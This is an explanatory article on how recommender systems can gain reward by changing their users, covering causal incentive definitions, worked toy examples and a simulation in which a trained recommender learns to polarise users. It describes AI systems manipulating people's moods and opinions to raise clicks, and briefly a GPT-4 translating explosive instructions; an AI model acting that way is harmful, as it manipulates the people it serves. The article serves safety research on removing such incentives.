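# Objectives that remove an AI system's incentive to influence its users

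## Background: why a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender system is a program that chooses which few posts, videos, articles or products to show a particular person out of a very large stock. Most recommenders learn from engagement (measurable responses such as clicks, likes or viewing time). The program shows the person something, records the response, and adjusts its later selections to increase engagement.

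What a person clicks on depends on their preferences, beliefs, moods and habits, which together make up the user state. The user state depends in turn on what the person reads and watches, including what the recommender shows them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a recommender can improve its score when it is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can make better predictions, or it can change the users so that they are easier to predict. Several AI safety researchers have proposed objectives (the quantities that training maximises) under which a system gains nothing by changing the user.

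### Russell's argument

Much of this literature starts from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), he argues that a feed designed to maximise clicks can do better in the long run by changing its users than by just sending them things that interest them. It does this by sending "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", a person more susceptible to whatever the system can send next. Each item is only a small nudge, but a heavy user of social media may receive hundreds a day, and their effects add up.

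In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) makes the same point about AI systems in general. Human preferences change with experience, so a machine whose task is to satisfy them may gradually mould them "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". Russell adds that the problem predates AI, since culture and propaganda have long shaped what people want to suit those in power.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some preferences would be easier to satisfy than others. A platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in many kinds. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate Russell's worry in terms of predictability: the system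 does well by making its users' preferences more predictable, when it was supposed to cater to the preferences they already had.

However, a predictable user does not always help a system that maximises clicks. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable, which is ideal for a system scored on prediction accuracy but earns a click-maximiser nothing. A click-maximiser benefits from predictability only if it has an item available that the user will almost certainly click.

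It is unclear how far any of this happens on real platforms. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell hedged that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and said that the companies hold the data that could settle the matter. There is better evidence for one premise, that feeds can change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X result supports the claim that a feed can change opinions, but it does not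 test the claim Russell's argument needs, that the algorithm had learned to change them because doing so served its objective. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that changing a person is slow and noisy, and that matching content to existing tastes brings in far more clicks.

### The feed as a sequence of decisions

The usual mathematical description of choices made one after another is the Markov decision process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write media recommendation in this form, with five ingredients:

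- The state is what the system has on record when it chooses, for example the user's clicks in each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day.
- An action is the item, or the bundle of items, that the system shows.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
- The reward function turns the result into a number, usually from clicks or likes.
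- The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

The system takes an action, the state changes, a reward arrives, and the cycle repeats. The rule by which the system chooses its action in each situation is its policy, written π. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches, by trial and error or from past records, for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

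$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_{t}\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when the system chooses or trains an action. With γ = 0, every term after the first vanishes. The best policy is then one-step, or myopic, and shows whatever the user, as they are now, is most likely to click. The system gains nothing by changing the user, because the benefit would come in later rewards, which are ignored. With a longer horizon, an action is credited both for the click it gets now and for its effect on later clicks. Russell's argument is about the credit for later clicks.

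According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but optimising for long-term engagement is a growing trend. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, gives an ideal objective of exactly the form above. The reward is 1 if the user comes back within a set time and 0 if not, and the expectation is over both the system's policy and the "user dynamics", which is how the user responds given their history and what they see.

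They do not optimise this sum directly, because return visits are rare and delayed, and full reinforcement learning needs a great deal of interaction data and must handle an enormous number of possible actions. Pinterest instead rewards earlier behaviour that predicts returning, such as saving an image or exploring in depth from one image to the next. To identify such behaviour, Wang and colleagues took users who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for what preceded at least three active days a week for the next two weeks. About 4 percent of these users became that active.

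The jump is a change of habit, and habits are part of the user state, so the reward follows signs that a person is becoming a different kind of user. That may be benign, since people come back to things that are good, and Pinterest's signals favour deep interest over shallow browsing and count against images that a user opens and closes within a second. But the ideal objective gives the same credit for a return visit whether the user found something they valued or acquired a habit they would rather not have.

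Live tests at Pinterest improved both engagement and retention, which shows that optimizing for longer-run rewards is commercially valuable, but not whether the gain came from changing users. The evidence from YouTube is similarly limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers a reinforcement-learning recommender that YouTube tested on live traffic, where one component raised watch time by 0.85 percent over the previous model. The design assumes that recommendations change users over time. The published work demonstrated a change in which videos reached users, but it did not isolate a change in the users themselves as the source of the gain.

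### The part of the user that the record leaves out

The state in a recommender's decision process is a record of behaviour, and two different people can leave the same record. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform. The system has recommended the same three articles about student politics to both, and both have clicked on all three. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their states are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to read the next article if it is about federal politics.

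Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the decision process needs an extra variable for the interests that a user's behaviour has not revealed. This variable can affect the next recorded state, since interests affect clicks. The system's action can affect the variable's later value, since reading can change interests. They do not say how strong this second effect is or what form it takes, only that a realistic model must allow for it.

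Carroll and colleagues model the hidden part in more detail. A user's preferences at time $t$ are a list of numbers $u_t$, each item of content is a list of numbers $x_t$ of the same length, and the item's value to the user is the product $u_t^{\top}x_t$, which is large when the two lists match. The preferences are part of a larger internal state $z_t$, which moves to a new value $z_{t+1}$ after each round with probabilities that depend on the old state and the list of items the user saw. The system records the lists of items and the user's choices, but not $z_t$. Carroll and colleagues also point out that ordinary engagement metrics assign no value to a change in preferences, good or bad. A system could completely change a person's tastes and still score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

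A system can exploit the user state without having access to it. It needs only a record in which clicks go up after certain sequences of recommendations, and training works the same way whatever the reason for the increase.

### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To distinguish between clicks that come from good matching and clicks that come from a changed user, we need a notation for causes. The standard one is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It includes a causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Each variable also has a structural function, which computes its value from the values of the nodes that point to it plus some background noise.

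Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a small model of a recommender with three variables: the posts $D$ that the system shows, the user's opinion $O$, and the clicks $U$. Posts affect opinion, and both posts and opinion affect clicks:

$$O=f^{O}(D,\varepsilon^{O}),\qquad U=f^{U}(D,O,\varepsilon^{U})$$

The two ε terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as the user's upbringing or whether they slept well. Given the ε terms and the posts, the functions determine everything else in the model.

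An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a chosen value. Formally, it replaces the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x, and the difference can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary clinic whose patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment A to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment B to everyone younger. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on B recover if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5 percent of those on B do. Yet A is the better treatment, since 40 percent of patients would recover if everyone were given A, against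 30 percent if everyone were given B. A platform's click logs can mislead in the same way. If the system shows angry articles mostly to people who are already angry, a high click rate on those articles does not reveal how they would affect a calm reader.

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had if some action or event had been different and the background noise had stayed the same. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the progression from observation to intervention to counterfactual as seeing, doing and imagining. In the recommender model, $O_d$ denotes the opinion this user would have had if the system had shown post $d$.

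Counterfactuals can also sit inside one another, and the objectives that remove the incentive to influence users depend on this. Everitt and colleagues write $U_{O_d}$ for the clicks this post would get if the user's opinion were what another post would have made it. The calculation has two stages:

1. Keep the user's background factors fixed, suppose the system had shown $d$, and work out the resulting opinion, $o=O_d$.
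2. Go back to the post the system really showed, force the opinion to equal $o$, and work out the clicks.

Suppose the real post is political and $d$ is apolitical. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the political post would get if the user had the opinions that apolitical content would have produced. Here the change of post affects clicks only through opinion, so comparing $U_{O_d}$ with the actual clicks $U$ isolates the contribution of the influence on opinion. Everitt and colleagues base their formal definition of an incentive on this comparison. No real user is ever in the situation that $U_{O_d}$ describes, because it combines one post's effect on opinion with a different post on the screen.

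### A three-article example

The following example is invented, and small enough to solve by hand. A feed shows a user three articles, one after another, and each article is either neutral or outrage-provoking. The user starts out calm. A single outrage article, clicked or not, makes the user agitated from then on. The chance of a click depends on the article and on the user's mood when it appears:

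| | Neutral article | Outrage article |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agitated user | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each click earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). In the notation above, the action $A_t$ is the article at step $t$, the user state $Z_t$ is calm or agitated, and the reward $R_t$ is the click. The structural function for mood makes $Z_{t+1}$ agitated if $Z_t$ is agitated or $A_t$ is an outrage article, and calm otherwise.

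There are eight possible sequences, with these expected totals:

| Articles shown | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| outrage, outrage, outrage | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.1 |
| neutral, outrage, outrage | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| neutral, neutral, neutral | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| outrage, neutral, outrage | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| outrage, outrage, neutral | 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| neutral, neutral, outrage | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
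| neutral, outrage, neutral | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| outrage, neutral, neutral | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 |

An ordinary long-run optimiser shows outrage three times. A one-step optimiser shows a neutral article first, because with a calm user a neutral article scores 0.5 and outrage scores 0.3. The user stays calm, so it makes the same choice at the next two steps, for a total of 1.5.

The standard method for solving such problems works backwards from the end. With one article left, a calm user is worth 0.5 clicks and an agitated user 0.9. With two left, the best plan for either user is to show outrage twice, which yields 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 clicks from a calm user and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 from an agitated one. At the first article, a neutral choice therefore leads to a total of 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 clicks and an outrage choice to 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1, so outrage is the better first choice. Compared with showing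 neutral articles throughout, the first outrage article loses 0.2 clicks, and each of the two later ones gains 0.4 because the user is now agitated.

Showing outrage three times remains the best plan under moderate discounting, for any γ above about 0.37. Even a system that weights the next click at only 40 percent of the present one would therefore still agitate the user. With more articles to show, the gain from agitating the user would be even larger.

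Agitation is not part of the reward, and the system does not need a concept of it. A learner that tries different sequences and totals the clicks from each will record more clicks in sessions that open with outrage. The example also fits the predictability version of Russell's argument, because the agitated user's click rates (0.2 and 0.9) are both closer to 0 or 1 than the calm user's (0.5 and 0.3).

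The second outrage article in the winning sequence gets 0.9 expected clicks. If the user's mood were what it would have been after a neutral first article, the same article would get 0.3, which is the value of the nested counterfactual. The difference of 0.6 is due entirely to the change in the user. Path-specific objectives, which count only some of the ways an action can affect the reward, use the 0.3.

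### Why a better reward is hard to write

One remedy is to keep the ordinary kind of optimiser and correct its reward. In the three-article example, subtracting a fixed penalty of more than 0.6 clicks whenever the user becomes agitated makes three neutral articles the best plan. But the designer has to know that agitation should be avoided and decide how many clicks to subtract for it.

A real person's user state includes political views, tastes, friendships and hopes, and the designer would need to assign a value to every way each of these might change. Farquhar and colleagues call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task". There may be no well-defined ethical ranking of the possibilities, or it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Even if a ranking exists, people may not trust the system's designers to describe it. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that,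 outside toy settings, a system could use too many means for designers to reward or penalise each one. Learning the reward from human feedback does not solve the problem, because a system can get better feedback by changing the people who give it.

A flat ban on changing preferences would also fail, because it would rule out changes that people want. Russell points out in the World Economic Forum interview that reading the Financial Times changes a person's preferences, and that nobody wants to remain a newborn baby. Most people think that university and travel change a person for the better and that brainwashing and cults do the opposite, but Russell knows of no general rule for telling good changes from bad ones. Asking users afterwards is not a reliable test, because a person whom a feed has radicalised will usually think the new views correct and the old ones deluded. In his essay, Russell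 raises the same difficulty by asking whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore keep the reward for clicks but change which of an action's effects can count towards it. They do not try to say which preferences users ought to have.

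## What counts as an incentive to influence someone

Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users depends on what it is rewarded for and on how users respond to what it shows them. Everitt and colleagues represent both in a causal influence diagram and use it to define the incentive precisely.

### Diagrams with decisions and rewards

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent has access to that variable's value when it chooses. No arrow leaves a utility node, and the arrows never form a loop.

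In the diagram for a content recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The arrows run as follows:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds a structural function for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the background noise. Once the agent adopts a policy, that policy becomes the decision node's function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions and nested counterfactuals have their usual meaning. An optimal policy is any policy that maximises expected total utility.

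The main results of Everitt and colleagues concern diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a Markov decision process.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can change its reward by way of its effect on $X$. Formally, given what the agent observes, $\mathbf{pa}^D$, every optimal policy $\pi^*$ must satisfy

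$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\right]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. (The 2021 definition leaves "for some $d$" implicit. An earlier version of the work, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, states it.) The right-hand side is the reward the agent expects from acting optimally. On the left, the agent takes the same optimal decision, but $X$ has the value that $d$ would have given it. If the two sides differ, the agent's effect on $X$ matters to its reward.

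In the three-article feed from the previous section, let the decision be the first article, keep the later two as outrage articles, and let $X$ be the user's mood when the second article appears. The best first article is outrage, which gives a total of 2.1 expected clicks. A neutral article would have left the user calm, so the left-hand side is the total for a feed that opens with outrage but where the user is still calm at the second article, which is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5. This differs from 2.1, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for acting on such an incentive by changing users to raise long-run reward.

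The definition requires only a difference, so it also covers influence that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose a feed shows a user two articles. A clickbait headline on the first gets 0.9 clicks but disappoints the user, so the second article gets only 0.3. An honest headline gets 0.5, and so does the article after it. Clickbait is the better choice, with 1.2 clicks in total against 1.0. If the user's mood were what the honest headline would have made it, clickbait would get 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Because 1.2 and 1.4 differ, there is an incentive on mood in the formal sense, even though the feed would get more clicks if clickbait did not disappoint the user.

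### What the graph can rule out

A diagram can often rule out an incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. In the recommender diagram, influenced opinions lie on such a path, but original opinions do not because the posts come too late to affect them.

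One direction of the proof is simple. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, setting $X$ to another value does not change the reward. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. For the other direction, the proof uses a model in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and the reward is the number that arrives at the end. The best choice is 1, and replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under 0 reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

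A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but whether it exists depends on the numbers. If agitated users clicked at exactly the same rates as calm ones, the three-article feed would have no incentive to agitate anybody, even if its designer had drawn an arrow from mood to clicks. The absence of a path rules out an incentive whatever the numbers are. In a one-step feed, for example, no path leads from the user's new mood to the reward, so no click rates could give the feed an incentive to influence that mood.

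### Ability, response and the value of control

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can affect the variable and the variable in turn affects the system's objective. A feed optimized for clicks may change how someone feels about a politician, but it has no instrumental control incentive on those feelings if they never affect what the person clicks on.

Responding to a variable is different again, and usually desirable. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would make a different decision under some change to the variable. A good recommender responds to the user's original opinions, since it should show different posts to people with different interests. It has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions because it cannot change them.

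The recommender could still benefit from control over original opinions if someone gave it that power. In decision theory, a variable has value of control when an agent could get more reward by choosing how the variable behaves. Carey and colleagues objected to an earlier definition of incentives based on this idea because it included things the agent could not bring about. Under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to cause this. The instrumental control incentive excludes such cases because it is defined using only the values of $X$ that the agent's decisions could produce.

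### Intention and side effects

In everyday language, someone who has an incentive to do something and then does it probably intended to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of intention that separates it from incentive. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

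In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money had been coming to him anyway. He would still have started the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway, so its loss was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

Leaving out a refinement about particular background conditions, the formal test compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$:

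$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[\,\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

On the right, the agent follows the alternative, but the variables in the set $Y$ take the values that $\pi$ would have given them. $Y$ must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would pass the test. It can contain several variables, because people often act for several reasons. Alice may give to charity to help others, to look good and to get a tax deduction, when none of these would be enough by itself. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but that was not part of her reason, and the minimality requirement excludes it.

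In the three-article feed, opening with a neutral article instead gets 1.7 clicks in total. If the user were going to be agitated anyway, the neutral opening would get 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3, more than the 2.1 from opening with outrage, so the test counts the agitation as intended. In the clickbait example, guaranteeing the user's disappointment would lower the honest headline's total to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, well below 1.2, so the disappointment is unintended even though there is an instrumental control incentive on mood. Intent and instrumental control incentives nevertheless have the same graphical criterion, so removing every path from the decision through $X$ to the reward rules out both.

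Intention also depends on what the agent believes, whereas the instrumental control incentive depends on how the environment really works. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example about a man named Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in this way.

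Ward and colleagues' definition builds on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018, under which an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it intends to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best possible one for the agent. Ward and colleagues criticise the older definition using the example of a recommender rewarded for viewing time. The recommender gets its best result when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. The older definition implies that the recommender intends viewing only when the user is asleep, while the newer one implies that it intends viewing only when its choice of content made the difference.

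A trained system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test: guarantee the outcome the system may be aiming for and see whether it acts differently. They tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the model gave its first answer at least partly to get help to the user.

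The test can mislead, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, but the test, taken literally, implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

### Impact and influence incentives

If a feed makes someone angrier, they may not care whether the effect was intended. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a recommender that shows persuasive videos because the user already likes them. The videos change the user's preferences, but the system does not show them for that purpose. The thesis includes *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a revised version of *Agent Incentives* that adds an impact incentive to cover such cases.

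This definition compares the optimal policy with a baseline policy $\pi'$ chosen by the analyst. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\delta\!\left(X^{\pi^*}(\varepsilon),\,X^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right]>c$$

where $\delta$ measures the distance between two values of $X$, $\varepsilon$ is the background noise, and $c$ is a threshold. The noise is the same in both terms, so the comparison is between one person under the optimal policy and the same person under the baseline. The graphical criterion is weaker than before. The decision must lead to $X$ and to a utility node, but $X$ itself need not lead to one.

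Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define an incentive to influence in terms of probabilities. They write $\theta_t$ for the user state at step $t$, which they call the person's cognitive state. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every optimal policy,

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi^*)\;\neq\;P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

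where $H$ is the horizon and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of always doing nothing. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy content has a reward of −100, and each later one has a reward of +100, because by then he likes it. Over two steps the gain merely cancels the loss. Over three or more, every optimal policy converts him, and the objective creates an influence incentive.

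All three definitions agree about the original three-article feed if the baseline and the "do nothing" policy both show neutral articles. They disagree if two details change. Suppose that a calm user clicks on outrage at a rate of 0.6, while the rate for neutral articles stays at 0.5, and that the system's horizon is one step. The system shows outrage first because the user prefers it, and the user becomes agitated.

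There is no instrumental control incentive, because the reward for the first article does not depend on the later mood. If $\delta$ is 1 when the moods differ and 0 when they match, the expected distance is 1, so there is an impact incentive. There is also an influence incentive, because the probability that the user is agitated at the second article is 1 instead of 0.

A system can also have an instrumental control incentive without having an impact or influence incentive. Suppose agitated users click on outrage at a rate of only 0.4, with the other rates as in the original table, and the system again maximises total clicks. Its best choice is now to show three neutral articles, which get 1.5 clicks. If the user were agitated from the second article onwards, the same articles would get 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive to keep the user calm,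 but it has no impact or influence incentive because it does just what the baseline does.

The two broader definitions can also give different results. Without the feed, an undecided voter might be equally likely to end up on the left or the right, depending on chance events. If the most clickable article reverses the result in every case, the voter always ends up on the opposite side from where they would have been, which counts as an impact. But the two probabilities are still equal, so the change doesn't count as influence under the influence definition.

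| Case | Instrumental control | Impact | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed, total clicks | yes | yes | yes |
| User already prefers outrage, next click only | no | yes | yes |
| Agitation reduces clicks, total clicks | yes | no | no |
| Voters' outcomes reversed, next click only | no | yes | no |

Carroll and colleagues prefer their broader definition because it is more cautious. They doubt that accidental effects on people are reliably milder than effects that an objective rewards. That doubt is reasonable, and an agitated user is no better off because the system gained nothing from it. Still, the narrower definition captures an important difference. A more capable optimiser will find more effective ways to agitate people if it has an instrumental control incentive like the one in the original feed. Without that incentive, greater capability doesn't push the system toward agitating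 people, though they may still change as a side effect.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

All of these definitions describe optimal policies for a given objective and diagram. The graphical criteria also require knowing which variables affect which, and they do not indicate how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues point out that some of the causal structure follows from design choices. For example, a designer knows whether the reward includes later clicks but may not know whether a post affects a user's mood.

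A trained system may also pursue something other than its training objective. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Similarly, a recommender could keep provoking its users even if its training objective gives it no reason to do so.

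Incentives at one step can also depend on mistakes at another. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens only with the code 9-9. If the agent has entered 9 as the first digit, it has an incentive to control the second. If it has entered 8, the second digit makes no difference. However, Carey proves that if no path in the graph runs from a decision through $X$ to a reward, there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$ at that decision, whatever the agent does at its other decisions.

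That guarantee depends on the diagram, and the same system can be diagrammed in more than one way. Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with an example about Q-learning. In this method, a system learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows one agent maximising future reward, the next state of the world lies on a path to that reward, so the criterion allows an incentive to control it. The analyst could instead treat only the last stage as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The next state is then not on any path to the utility, and the incentive disappears from the analysis. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its effects on the world may be just as finely tuned to its objective.

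## User tampering and how it differs from reward tampering

An incentive to change users matters in practice only if training produces a policy that acts on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore give two definitions of user tampering, one for recommenders that could learn to tamper and one for trained recommenders that do. They also trained a recommender on simulated users, and it learned to polarise most of them.

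### Learnable and exploited tampering

Their causal influence diagram contains the recorded state $S_t$, the recommendation $A_t$, the reward $R_t$ and a hidden variable $\theta^T_t$. The hidden variable stands for the interests that the record leaves out, such as those that distinguish Alice from Bob in the first section. The worrying route through the diagram is

$$A_t\rightarrow\theta^T_{t+1}\rightarrow S_{t+2}\rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

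A recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect whether the user clicks on the next item, and the click earns a reward. Other routes to reward run only through the recorded state, such as when a well-chosen article gets a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard those routes as safe because they are what the designers wanted.

Tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden variable at some step. This requires both a path in the diagram and that the influence raise the expected reward. The clickbait headline in the previous section created an instrumental control incentive on the reader's mood, but disappointing the reader was not an instrumental goal, because it reduced the feed's clicks.

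A learnable strategy may still go unlearned, for instance because training stops too early. The second definition therefore looks at the policy that training actually produced. Let $\pi$ be that policy, and let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if there is at least one state $s_t$ in which the two policies make different recommendations:

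$$\pi(s_t)\neq\pi'(s_t)$$

The three-article feed from the first section meets this definition. If nothing could agitate the user, the best policy would show only neutral articles instead of opening with outrage.

### Teaching, restraint and chance

The second definition also covers behaviour that few people would call tampering. Suppose a video site makes two recommendations to someone who knows no chemistry. The viewer clicks on light entertainment with probability 0.5, an introductory chemistry lesson with probability 0.4 and an advanced lesson with probability 0.1. After the introductory lesson, the probability for the advanced one rises to 0.9. The site gets the most clicks by recommending the two lessons in order, with 1.3 expected clicks against 1.0 for entertainment twice. If lessons could not change the viewer, the best plan would be entertainment both times. The site therefore exploits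 user tampering, under this definition, when it recommends the lessons. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so a new interest in chemistry is the kind of change they mean.

A system can even meet the definition by avoiding an effect on its users. Suppose a calm user clicks on outrage articles at a rate of 0.6 and on neutral ones at 0.5, but outrage agitates the user, who then clicks on anything at a rate of only 0.2. Over three articles, the best plan is to show two neutral ones and then an outrage article, for an expected 1.6 clicks. If outrage agitated nobody, the best plan would be to show outrage every time. The two policies differ from the first article, where the real feed shows a neutral one to keep the user calm.

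Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty in their own model of changing preferences. When they kept the mathematics of an example and changed only the story, influence that had looked objectionable could look desirable. A definition that mentions only policies and rewards cannot distinguish the chemistry lesson from the outrage article. The second definition does identify a policy whose choices depend on the fact that recommendations change people. Whether the change is bad is a separate judgement, but the word "tampering" already implies that it is.

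A more technical problem is that training results vary by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained their recommender several times and got the same strategy each time, "with small natural variations". But the definition is met if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ in even one state. The record in their simulation consists of six counts, which can take about 1.6 million combinations before the last recommendation. Many of these hardly ever occur in training, so two policies trained in exactly the same world would very probably differ on some of them. Read literally, the definition would then count this as tampering even if recommendations had no effect on anybody.

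One fix is to train many recommenders in each world and test whether their policies differ more between worlds than between runs in the same world. It would also help to measure how much reward the difference adds, since a difference in a state that almost never arises matters little. Comparing optimal policies instead would remove the chance variation, except where several policies are optimal, but the definition would then no longer describe the trained system.

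### The simulated news feed

The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The record contains the number of articles shown from each source and the number of clicks on each. A click earns 1, and with a discount factor of 0.999 later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. The five types of user start with these chances of clicking:

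| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule for polarisation. Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting chance capped at 0.75. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users. No article polarises centrist users. The rule greatly simplifies a finding from field research, in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan.

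Showing a strong-left user a right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3, because the chance of a click is 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the factor averages 1.1, for example, each left-wing article shown afterwards gains 0.04 expected clicks. Eight of those articles make up the loss, so exploiting the rule increases total clicks early in a session of 30 articles but not near the end.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with an ordinary form of Q-learning, picking one of the five users at random for each session. Industrial systems tend to use deep Q-learning, which relies on a neural network. They chose the ordinary form because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even if a tampering one scored higher. They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 sessions with each type of user.

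With the two left-wing users, the sessions had three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, the feed showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often than they would have at the start.

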